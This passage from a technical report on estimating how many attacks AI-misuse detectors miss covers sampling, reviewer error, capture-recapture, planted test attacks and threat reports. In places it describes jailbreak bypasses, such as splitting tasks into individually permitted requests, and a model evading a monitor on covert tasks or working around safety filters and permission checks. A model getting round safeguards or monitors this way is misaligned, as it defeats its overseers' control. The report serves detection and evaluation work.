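| Breast cancer cases | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Proprietary data | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The breast cancer row best supports combining the methods. The risk score there was so poor that weighting alone did worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made the combination do better than random sampling. On another set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, weighting alone did better than the combination, with an efficiency of 3.44 compared with 2.20. The difference in the table's last row is well within the margin of error.

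These tests measured all of a classifier's errors together, at error rates from 0.44% to 19%, so they provide little evidence about finding one attack in 100,000 requests. At that rate, the choice of groups would matter greatly. If the example service put its 100,000 riskiest requests in one group, that group would be 1% of the unflagged traffic, so it would get only 100 of the 10,000 reviews. Finding attacks would then depend entirely on the weighting within groups. Grouping by product or language would be better, since it guarantees that some requests from each are reviewed, while weighting still favours the risky requests within each group.

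### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers sometimes mislabel samples, which we have ignored so far. When attacks are rare, even a very low error rate can ruin the estimate.

Let *a* be the true share of attacks in the reviewed traffic, *r* the reviewer's recall and *f* the reviewer's false-positive rate. The share that the reviewer labels as attacks, *b*, follows the same equation as a detector's flags:

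*b* = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

Here the team can estimate *r* and *f* by giving the reviewer items whose answers it already knows. Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *b* − *f* = *a*·(*r* − *f*), so:

*a* = (*b* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

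Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of items break the policy. A reviewer with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly labels 0.09% of all items as violations and wrongly labels another 0.0999%. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Applying the formula gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the true rate.

#### Why the correction fails for very rare attacks

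The same reviewer would do much worse on the example service's unflagged traffic, where the 100 misses are one request in 100,000. In a sample of 10,000, the reviewer would wrongly label about ten harmless requests as attacks. Scaling that up to all unflagged traffic would give an estimate of about 10,000 misses instead of 100, and the detector's recall would appear to be 8% instead of 90%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can't fix this unless the team has an extremely precise estimate of *f*. Testing the reviewer on 384,000 harmless requests would give *f* to within about 0.01 percentage points, but that uncertainty alone corresponds to about 1,100 requests a day, or 11 times the true number of misses.

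A second check takes much less work. The reviewer marks only about ten of the 10,000 requests as attacks, so a specialist can examine every request marked. Pinterest similarly sends the violations that most influence its estimate to policy specialists when the measured rate moves suspiciously. A second check removes false alarms but can't recover attacks that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches only half the attacks, finding none in 10,000 requests means the detector could have missed up to about 6,000 attacks instead of 3,000, and the lower limit on its recall falls from 23% to 13%.

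#### When the reviewer's error rates don't apply

The correction also becomes unstable when a reviewer is barely better than guessing, because *r* − *f* is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that error rates measured in one setting can be badly wrong in another. When a language model graded biology answers, *r* − *f* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, reusing error rates across models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A reviewer's error rates on last year's jailbreaks may be just as misleading for this year's prompt injections.

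The formula can't correct the results of a reviewer that never marks anything. In that case *b*, *r* and *f* are all zero, so the formula becomes 0 / 0 and any true rate of defects would fit. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from a company's own agent, which took food and drink orders in conversation. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them found 23 distinct defects.

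The cause was that the company had never connected the language model's notes about suspected bugs to the check that decided whether a conversation passed. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote such notes for 125. Zhang and colleagues looked for ordinary defects, not attacks, but a service that reviews its traffic with a language model could easily make the same mistake.

### How rarity affects human reviewers

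Human reviewers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the first experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

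Taking the majority view of several people, the usual remedy, made things worse here. Individual students missed more than half of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more than a typical student did. If each person has a chance *c* of being right and they judge independently, the majority of three is right with probability *c*<sup>3</sup> + 3*c*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *c*), which is lower than *c* whenever *c* is below one half.

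Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial medical-labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave participants feedback on those. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers from 20% to 50%, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

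When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, groups giving yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of cancerous cells. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms, even though the unlabelled images hadn't changed. The best result at 20% came from asking for probabilities and recalibrating them against the images with known answers, both for each person and for the group. This reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Recalibrating only the individual answers made the group miss more than half the cancerous cells.

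A service should therefore mix known attacks into its reviewers' queue and tell the reviewers how they did. This will cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if a specialist checks every suspected attack. Epping and colleagues didn't test prevalence below 10%, so their miss rates shouldn't be used as predictions for one attack in 100,000. Their results suggest that a team should measure its reviewers' recall under realistic conditions before relying on a sample in which they found no attacks.

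A detector trained on reviewers' labels can also repeat their misses. Image classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed about 24% of cancerous cells, nearly as many as the people who supplied the labels did.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

Another approach, called capture–recapture, avoids reading large amounts of harmless traffic. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of animals in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks. A service can apply the same method to the attacks found by two detectors.

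Suppose detector A finds 900 attacks, detector B finds 600, and 540 of these are the same attacks. Reviewers have confirmed them all.

| | B finds the attack | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A finds the attack** | 540 | 360 |
| **A misses it** | 60 | unknown |

Detector A found 900 attacks, including 540 of the 600 that detector B found, or 90%. If A also finds 90% of all attacks, the total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two detectors' counts divided by their overlap, here 900 × 600 / 540 = 1,000. Together the detectors found 960, so by this estimate both missed 40.

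This calculation assumes that A is equally likely to find an attack whether or not B finds it. If there were another 1,000 attacks of a kind that neither detector could recognise, the counts would still be 900, 600 and 540 and the estimate would still be 1,000, but the true total would be 2,000 and A's recall would be 45%. The standard 95% confidence interval, about 983 to 1,017, would exclude the true total because it accounts for chance but not for a wrong assumption. The shared blind spot in Biswas's benchmark tests shows that this is a realistic danger for AI detectors.

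More data won't reveal the problem, because models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals, as Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They advise against producing any estimate if nobody can justify the assumption that links the observed cases to the unobserved ones. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) similarly describes the observed overlap as "completely uninformative" about the share caught unless the analyst adds assumptions.

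#### Allowing for dependence

A team that can't assume independence can ask how the total changes as the detectors become more alike. The odds ratio is a convenient measure of this. It compares B's odds of finding an attack that A found with B's odds of finding one that A missed, and equals 1 if the detectors are independent. With an odds ratio of *Γ*, the number of attacks that both missed is:

*Γ* × (360 × 60) / 540 = 40*Γ*

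If the team believes the odds ratio is between 1 and 5, both detectors missed between 40 and 200 attacks. The total is then 1,000 to 1,160, and A's recall is 78% to 90%. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops confidence intervals from such limits. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single number, but the team still has to choose the limits. The team would have to allow an odds ratio of 26 for the range to include the true total of 2,000.

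The study design can also make the two catches independent. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that the second catch can be a random sample of the population. For an AI service, this means replacing detector B with reviewers who read randomly chosen requests, so their chance of seeing an attack doesn't depend on whether detector A flagged it. But if 10 million requests include 1,000 attacks, a sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average, so rarity is a problem again.

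#### A test with a known total

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture against known totals. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while interrupting the systems that logged their actions, and kept a separate record of the true number of actions. An estimate combining the logs with a record of the environment's final state gave a 95% interval that contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90%.

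When the estimate used only two logs that lost records in the same interruptions, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made log losses a fifth more common for actions that left no trace in the final state. Only 19% of the intervals then contained the true total, but the intervals were barely wider than before, and nothing in the output would have warned the user.

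Lost log entries differ from missed attacks, partly because attackers try to avoid detection. The experiment still gives good reason to pair detectors that use different kinds of evidence. Two classifiers that read the same prompts and were trained on similar data make a poor pair. It would be better to pair a classifier that reads prompts with an investigation of what accounts did later, though a careful attacker might avoid both.

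### Planting test attacks

A service can also send known attacks through its live system and count how many the detector flags. Because the service knows how many it planted, it can calculate recall on them directly. If the detector flags 450 of 500 planted attacks, recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 92%.

*CascadeLedger* (2026) uses this approach to test an auditing tool for systems that pass work between language models. Checks on the recorded events found 67% of the deliberately introduced faults. Adding replays of a small sample of the system's decisions raised this to 98%. These were software faults, not attacks, but recall is calculated the same way.

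Unlike a benchmark, planted attacks go through every step that real requests do. They can reveal that a new product's traffic bypasses the detector or that flags never reach the reviewers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few planted defects would have exposed the missing connection between the language model's notes and the final check. The team has to use attacks that can't do real harm, keep a private list of them, and remove them from its counts of real attacks. It should also make sure the detector can't recognise them by a shared feature, such as coming from the same test account.

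Recall measured on planted attacks applies only to the kinds of attack the team planted. Using it, or recall on a benchmark, to estimate the total number of attacks assumes that the detector catches the same share of real attacks.

*How much malware is out there, anyway?*, from the security company Sophos, relies on a similar assumption. Sophos estimated its malware detector's error rates from labelled files that had also appeared in customers' data. It then simulated a week in May 2020 with many different shares of malware and kept the simulations whose number of detections matched the real one. This gave a median estimate of 0.4% malware, with a 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.6%, and about 40,000 missed files. The interval is so wide because the simulations included uncertainty about the error rates, but it doesn't account for the possibility that unlabelled malware was of a different kind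 from the malware in the labelled files.

Planting attacks in the reviewers' queue, after the detector, measures the reviewers' recall instead. This makes a random sample much more useful, because the estimate can account for attacks that the reviewers miss. Suppose they catch 80% of the planted attacks and find no real ones in a random sample of 300,000 unflagged requests. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 3 / (300,000 × 0.8), or about 125 misses among all the unflagged requests. The detector's recall would be at least 88%, provided that the reviewers recognise real attacks as often as planted ones.

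## What companies report from detectors in use

A company could estimate its detectors' recall on live traffic from random samples and planted attacks. Most of the figures Anthropic published during 2026 are of other kinds, such as changes in the number of blocks or results on collected examples. Some are good evidence about false alarms, but they are much weaker evidence about missed attacks.

### Fable 5.2's fall in blocks

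Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The drop was about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. The figures come from early testing on Claude.ai, the programming tool Claude Code and the office-work agent Cowork. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

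These percentages measure a change in flags, which could have causes other than a more accurate filter, such as a change of policy. When Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Blocks on those requests would have fallen even if the filter had become no better at recognising attacks.

The number of blocks may also fall because users switch products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, and that organisations doing legitimate security or biomedical work can apply to use it. Anthropic recently expanded the programmes that grant access. If professional testers who used to set off many of Fable's blocks switch to Mythos, blocks on Fable will fall.

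Replaying the same stored requests through both filters would rule out this second explanation. Pogorelec's account doesn't say whether Anthropic did this, or whether the 55% refers to blocks per request, per session or per user.

Even a replay would leave recall unknown. Suppose that in a replay Fable 5.1 blocked 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them real attacks, and Fable 5.2 blocked 4,500. The new filter might catch all 1,000 attacks and cut false alarms from 9,000 to 3,500, or it might catch only 500 attacks and cut false alarms to 4,000. Honest users would notice little difference between the two cases, but in the second, half of the attacks that the old filter blocked would get through.

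If the new filter catches as many attacks as the old one in the same traffic, the fall in blocks limits how precise the old filter can have been. Those attacks must all be among the 45% of blocks that remain, so at most 45% of Fable 5.1's blocks can have been correct. The same reasoning gives limits of 40% for cybersecurity and 60% for biology. So if Anthropic's robustness claim holds for live attacks, most of the old cybersecurity blocks were false alarms.

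Describing the requests that a filter has stopped blocking is more useful than giving the percentage alone. For example, when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August, it told users to expect far fewer interruptions on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and readers can see that these questions are harmless.

Comparing each filter only with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline. If each of four updates caught 5% fewer attacks than the version before it, the last would catch about 81% as many as the original (0.95<sup>4</sup>). Each loss might be too small for a test to detect, so a company should also compare new filters with the oldest version it can still run.

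### The evidence for robustness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports detailed tests of the previous model's safeguards. That model's cybersecurity filter has two stages, like the production design that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A probe selects which traffic a trained language model then examines.

One test measures recall directly, as the share of harmful examples that the filter flags across all categories. Fable 5.1's filter "fully saturates" this test, meaning that it reached the top of the scale, so the test can show only whether a later filter is worse, not whether it is better. The result also applies only to attacks like the examples. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful exchanges, altered versions that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from automated testers. In describing the test, Anthropic doesn't say whether the test examples came from the same sources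 as the training data. In Fomin's experiments, whether they did made a large difference to recall.

Anthropic tested its filters on real traffic by sampling requests that asked for help finding software vulnerabilities and having a language model grade them. It separated searches of source code, which Fable 5.1 permits, from searches of compiled programs, which the model blocks because attackers are more likely to lack the source. The sample came only from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had selected, so the test couldn't count attacks that the probes missed. It is still useful for comparing filters on the same requests, and it showed that Sonnet 5's filter didn't catch all the prohibited searches.

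The evidence on false positives is stronger because it is clear which sessions were counted, and all the safeguards were tested on the same kind of work. Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model select the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

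Grading errors could still distort the measured false-positive rate. Suppose the language model selects 1,000 sessions as defensive, but 20 are really attacks. If the filter blocks 15 of those attacks and 10 of the 980 harmless sessions, its measured false-positive rate is 2.5%, while the true rate is 1.0%. Blocking more of the mislabelled attacks would raise the measured rate further.

Tests with attackers that adapt when blocked give direct evidence of robustness. In one such test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls per session, told it when the safeguards blocked a request, and let it return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report, but it reran the older models on the new set, so the comparison is fair.

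Outside testers at Trajectory Labs also spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, testers like them would need at least 25 hours on average to find one. This is modest assurance, and it applies only to Fable 5.1. Showing that Fable 5.2 is equally robust would require repeating such tests with the new safeguards, regardless of how the number of blocks changes.

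### Why published percentages are hard to compare

Companies publish similar-sounding percentages about safeguards, but with different denominators. The table includes OpenAI's refusal figure for Astra from the first section and Anthropic's figure for the filter it trained after the Fable 5 incident. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, correctly described Anthropic's figure as a rate for one jailbreak technique.

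| Published figure | What it measures | Denominator | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2: about 55% fewer blocks | Change in flags | Fable 5.1's blocks in early testing | Recall, and how many blocks were correct |
| Fable 5's retrained filter: over 99% | Recall on one known technique | Attempts using that technique | Recall on other techniques |
| Fable 5.1: 94.67% harmless responses | The model's own behaviour | Harmful test prompts | How many prompts a detector would flag |
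| Astra: 91.5% refusals | The model's own behaviour | Cybersecurity jailbreak tests | How many prompts a detector would flag |
| Mythos 5.1: 22% stealth success | Covert tasks completed without detection | Attempts in a simulated environment | How often the monitor misses a completed task |

Anthropic and OpenAI ran different tests, so the figures for Fable 5.1 and Astra don't show which company's model is safer. Anthropic used single requests in seven languages, covering 16 policy areas, while OpenAI used cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic also ran its test without the additional detectors that protect the live service. Adding the instructions that Fable 5.1 receives on Claude.ai raised its harmless-response rate to 99.53%, so its failure rate on the same kind of test fell from 5.33% to 0.47%.

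The last row concerns a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models rather than by users. Mythos 5.1 had a stealth success rate of 22% without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. If the denominator includes attempts that failed for other reasons, 22% could mean that the model completed 22% of its tasks and the monitor missed all of them, or that the model completed 44% and the monitor missed half of those. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, reached 15% against an older monitor. Because both the model and the monitor changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the monitor improved.

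Anthropic reports that when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the monitor caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The true share could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

Anthropic also says Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections, but that result, too, is about the model, not a detector.

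### Alerts caused by ordinary use of AI

Data from company security teams show how changes in harmless activity can overwhelm a detector. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes about 16.9 million alerts from corporate security operations centres, the teams that monitor company systems for intrusions. About 73,000 of these alerts (0.43%) involved AI tools and agents.

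These were mostly alerts about employees using AI, and not about people attacking it. A coding agent may read stored passwords, open network connections and download software as part of its work, which can look like the start of a break-in. The article sorts the AI-related alerts into three groups:

| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (legitimate activity) | 94.1% | 68,700 |
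| Security risk without a confirmed break-in | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

Precision is therefore 0.02% if only confirmed attacks count, or about 5.8% if the team also wants to find risks such as an agent running with its safeguards disabled. Neither figure measures recall, because the analysis starts with alerts. The attack count is also sensitive to sorting mistakes. If one in 1,000 of the alerts labelled as noise were a real attack, that would add 69 attacks, more than four times the number the article reports.

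AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The article gives this figure for both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts, which is possible only if the total number of alerts hardly changed. Either way, the rise reflects growing use of AI at least as much as any growth in danger.

The data appear to come from a business that handles alerts for its customers. Such a business benefits if readers decide they need more help, and the article warns that teams planning for current volumes will soon have too little capacity. The 94.1% figure still illustrates how changes in harmless use can raise false alarms even when the detector and the attackers stay the same.

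### When attackers abandon a method

A detector can also make its own results look worse by deterring attackers. *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, by Yeh, Lee and Pan, gives an example in which Persona, a company that sells identity checks, deploys a model that detects stolen identity documents. Within hours, fraudsters notice that stolen documents no longer work and stop using them. The model then catches fewer frauds, and its measured precision and recall fall. The company withdraws the model, and the fraudsters return.

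Recall falls because deterrence changes the mix of attacks. The earlier point that recall doesn't depend on the attack rate holds only while that mix stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks by method A and 20% of those by method B, and raises 1,000 false alarms a day.

| Situation | Method A attacks | Method B attacks | Caught | Missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
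| Before attackers react | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 44% |
| Most users of A give up | 100 | 200 | 135 | 165 | 45% | 12% |
| Most users of A switch to B | 100 | 900 | 275 | 725 | 28% | 22% |

If most users of method A give up, recall falls to 45% even though fewer attacks get through than before. If they switch to method B instead, the number of missed attacks more than triples. The number of caught attacks falls in both cases, but it falls further when attackers give up, so a team that judged its detector by confirmed flags would be more alarmed by successful deterrence than by evasion.

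The team can plant attacks that use method A to test whether the detector still catches them. If it flags about 95% of them, the team should keep it, even if real examples have become rare. To learn whether attackers gave up or switched methods, the team also needs evidence about traffic the detector didn't flag, which it could get by reviewing a random sample or investigating the accounts involved.

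Yeh and colleagues give no data for their example, and a vendor has an interest in arguing that a detector may still be worth paying for even if it catches little. A detector that doesn't work would also catch little. The mechanism is plausible, but a company should test for it before using it to explain a fall in flags.

#### Persona's alternative measures

Persona tries to avoid the problem by fixing the share of all users that the model may wrongly reject, then measuring recall on a maintained collection of known attacks. It chooses the threshold as follows:

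1. Score a sample of live users and sort them from highest risk to lowest.
2. Have reviewers label them in that order, stopping when the number of honest users reaches the limit.
3. Use the last score as the threshold.
4. Measure the share of attacks in the collection that reach it.

Reviewers would stop after finding 1,000 harmless requests if there were 10 million requests and a limit of 0.01%. If they had also found 400 attacks by then, they would have read 1,400 requests. Persona typically deploys a model at this limit if it catches at least 40% of the collected attacks. It requires 60% at a limit of 0.1% and 80% at 1%. These are minimum requirements, not results its models achieved.

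Recall on the collection doesn't fall when attackers leave, so it is much steadier than recall on live traffic, but it covers only attacks that Persona has collected. If Persona runs several models, each with its own 0.1% limit on false rejections, the combined rate can exceed 0.1% because the models wrongly reject different people. Persona accepts this temporarily and periodically resets the thresholds for the whole system.

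Yeh and colleagues also assume that honest users don't adapt to the detector, which is doubtful for an AI service. For example, Anthropic advises people whose security work doesn't run on Fable 5.1 to use Opus 5 with verified access. As these users leave, false alarms on Fable fall, and a company could mistake their departure for an improvement in the filter's accuracy.

### What to publish and what outsiders should check

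Publishing detector performance could help attackers. Yeh and colleagues observe that fraudsters find the weakest point in a system and exploit it at scale. They could use a table of recall by attack type to find that point, so a company has good reason to withhold the details of a weakness until it has fixed it. Pinterest keeps its absolute violation rates confidential, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes an appendix on monitoring its models, is public only in redacted form.

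This argument doesn't justify withholding everything. Attackers can already learn a lot by sending requests and seeing which ones the service blocks. They would gain little from knowing how many items a test contained, who labelled them, or whether a percentage counts requests or accounts, but readers need those details to interpret the result. A company could publish them with an overall recall figure and its confidence interval, and give the breakdown by attack type to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement.

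Outside review also matters because companies decide what counts as a failure of their own safeguards. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work to fix a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that the company's policy allows individually. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a less capable model supplied critical steps. Judged request by request, the filter followed its policy and made no errors, even though Fable helped the testers produce those four exploits.

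Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, which would make the four successes less serious. This is only an expectation, but an independent reviewer could test it. Anthropic did run such a comparison after Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and found that every other model it tested, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic's own testing had still missed the gap that the outside researchers found.

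A reviewer can't use blocked requests alone to check a claim that a new filter misses no more attacks than the old one. The company would have to let the reviewer sample the requests that each filter passed, or plant attacks that the company hasn't seen.

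## Threat reports: turning known cases into tests

Threat reports, in which companies describe abuse they found and stopped, are a good source of new attacks for testing a detector. They record what real attackers did, which a benchmark may not. But a company can only report the cases it knows about, and it often knows about them because a detector caught something, so recall measured on those cases is usually too high.

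### What threat reports contain

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly using Claude's answers to train a competing model. A case usually describes who the attackers were, what they used Claude for, and how Anthropic responded. Many also list technical traces, such as web domains, that other companies can look for in their own records.

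Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. They include nine influence operations and one fraud operation, but these counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

The most useful details for a tester are often the failures. One Iranian attacker asked Claude for help with surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the attacker split the work into smaller tasks over several sessions. A test set containing only the openly malicious requests would have missed this weakness.

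In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample probably under-represents attackers Anthropic banned after a few prompts. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

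OpenAI publishes shorter reports, often about one or two operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably from China. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* followed in July, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation.

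The Russian operation in the October report ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians. A detector built to find AI-written propaganda would have no basis for flagging that research.

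Google and Microsoft publish threat reports too. Anthropic mentions a Google tracker of distillation attacks from earlier in 2026, and a Microsoft report from July on a way of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel WiFi. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group that used the same method and used Claude to help build and run its tools. Reading several companies' reports together makes sense because attackers rarely keep to one service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation.

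### Shared names for attack techniques

Companies describe similar attacks in different words, so testers need common names to compare reports. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two widely used lists of attack techniques. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer networks. ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, covers attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and copying a model by collecting its answers. Both group techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or avoiding detection.

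MITRE releases new versions of ATLAS several times a year, without a fixed timetable. In late 2025, for example, it added a group of techniques aimed at AI agents. A company that measures its test coverage against ATLAS should record which version it used. Suppose it has tested its detectors against 32 of 40 relevant techniques, or 80%. If MITRE then adds ten more relevant techniques, coverage drops to 64% even though the detectors are no worse.

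Some abuse doesn't fit either list well. ATLAS suits a case where a criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system to make it hand over access keys. ATT&CK suits most of the cyber cases, and Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions they observed to it. But they found that the most dangerous attackers stood out by letting an AI agent run whole stages of an attack without human direction, and ATT&CK has no technique number for that. Influence operations and romance scams are even harder to match, so a team will need some labels of its own.

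### From a case to a test

Turning a reported case into a test takes seven steps:

1. Extract the attacker's behaviours from the report.
2. Map each behaviour to a listed technique, or give it a local label if none fits.
3. Check whether any existing detector should catch it.
4. Build labelled test items, including harmless ones that look similar.
5. Replay stored traffic through the current detector and the proposed fix.
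6. Record recall and the false-positive rate before and after the fix.
7. Add the items to the regression set, the collection on which the team tests every later version.

The fraud case in Anthropic's report illustrates these steps. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude wrote the messages for about three-quarters of the profiles, though the studio told users that everyone was human. Paid workers ran the other profiles and joined video calls to make the apps seem genuine. Users had to pay to keep chatting. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

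#### Behaviours, techniques and coverage

The main behaviours to extract are hiding from users that they are talking to an AI, running thousands of such personas at once, and spreading the traffic over many accounts obtained through resellers. The team should also note where each behaviour would be visible. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Anthropic also found that no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges, so the detector needs information about whole accounts.

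ATLAS covers how this fraud began and ended, with entries for setting up accounts and for causing people financial harm. It has no close match for a persona that pretends to be human, so the team could add a label such as "undisclosed AI persona".

The next step is to compare these behaviours with the existing detectors. Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch accounts from the reseller networks that the studio used, so a team could mark the reseller accounts as "probably covered" and the personas as "probably a gap". The gap would matter if the studio found a less suspicious way to get accounts, because the other detectors probably wouldn't stop it.

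#### Building the test and recording the result

For this case, the test items should be accounts. The harmless ones should include accounts that run honest companion apps, whose instructions look much like the studio's. Without them, a detector could score well by flagging every app with romantic role-play.

All 2.36 million messages came from one operation, so the team has only one independent example of this kind of fraud. Splitting the messages randomly between training and testing would probably inflate recall, as ordinary splits did in Fomin's experiments, so a separate operation makes a better test. In 2025 Anthropic had found a service that wrote dating-app messages for scammers, and the team could test on that case without using it to develop the fix.

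Here are some invented results:

| Test items | Flagged by the old detector | Flagged by the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| 120 accounts from the reported operation | 18 (15%) | 102 (85%) |
| 40 accounts from the earlier scam service, kept out of the fix | 6 (15%) | 22 (55%) |
| 300 honest companion apps | 3 (1%) | 6 (2%) |

The 55% is a better guide than the 85% to how the new detector would do against another romance scam, though it comes from only one other operation. The false-positive rate appears to have doubled, but a difference of three apps could be chance. The team should test more honest apps before it releases the fix.

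Some cases are hard to label. Anthropic describes two research projects on toxins that its biology filter mostly didn't block. The filter is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known biological weapons, and these projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Counting the projects as misses would penalize the filter for something it wasn't built to do, but omitting them would hide a possible gap in the company's defences. It is best to label them "outside this detector's scope" and count them separately.

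#### Replaying stored traffic

Replaying stored traffic through a new detector can find more victims of the same scheme, or more attackers using it. Suppose the detector raises 50 new flags in a month of stored traffic, and reviewers confirm that ten of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. The company should act on those ten accounts, but it shouldn't use them to measure the new detector's recall, which would be 100% because the detector found them all. It can use them to test a detector that works differently.

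Investigators can also search stored traffic without a new detector. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such searches work only if the company kept the data, and one platform in the biology cases hid its content by using a service with no data retention.

Once the fix is released, the test items go into the regression set. The team usually fixes each failure, so recall on this set tends towards 100%. The set is good for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work, but a high score on it is weak evidence that the detector will catch the next new case.

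### How much of this work AI can do

Reading long reports and comparing them with hundreds of detectors is slow. Microsoft described an AI-assisted workflow in 2026 that does a first pass in three stages:

1. A language model extracts possible attack behaviours from a report, together with the data a detector would need to see them.
2. The model matches each behaviour to ATT&CK, one at a time, using relevant entries that the system has looked up.
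3. The system searches a catalogue of existing detectors for similar descriptions. A language model then checks each match and marks the behaviour as "likely covered" or a "likely gap".

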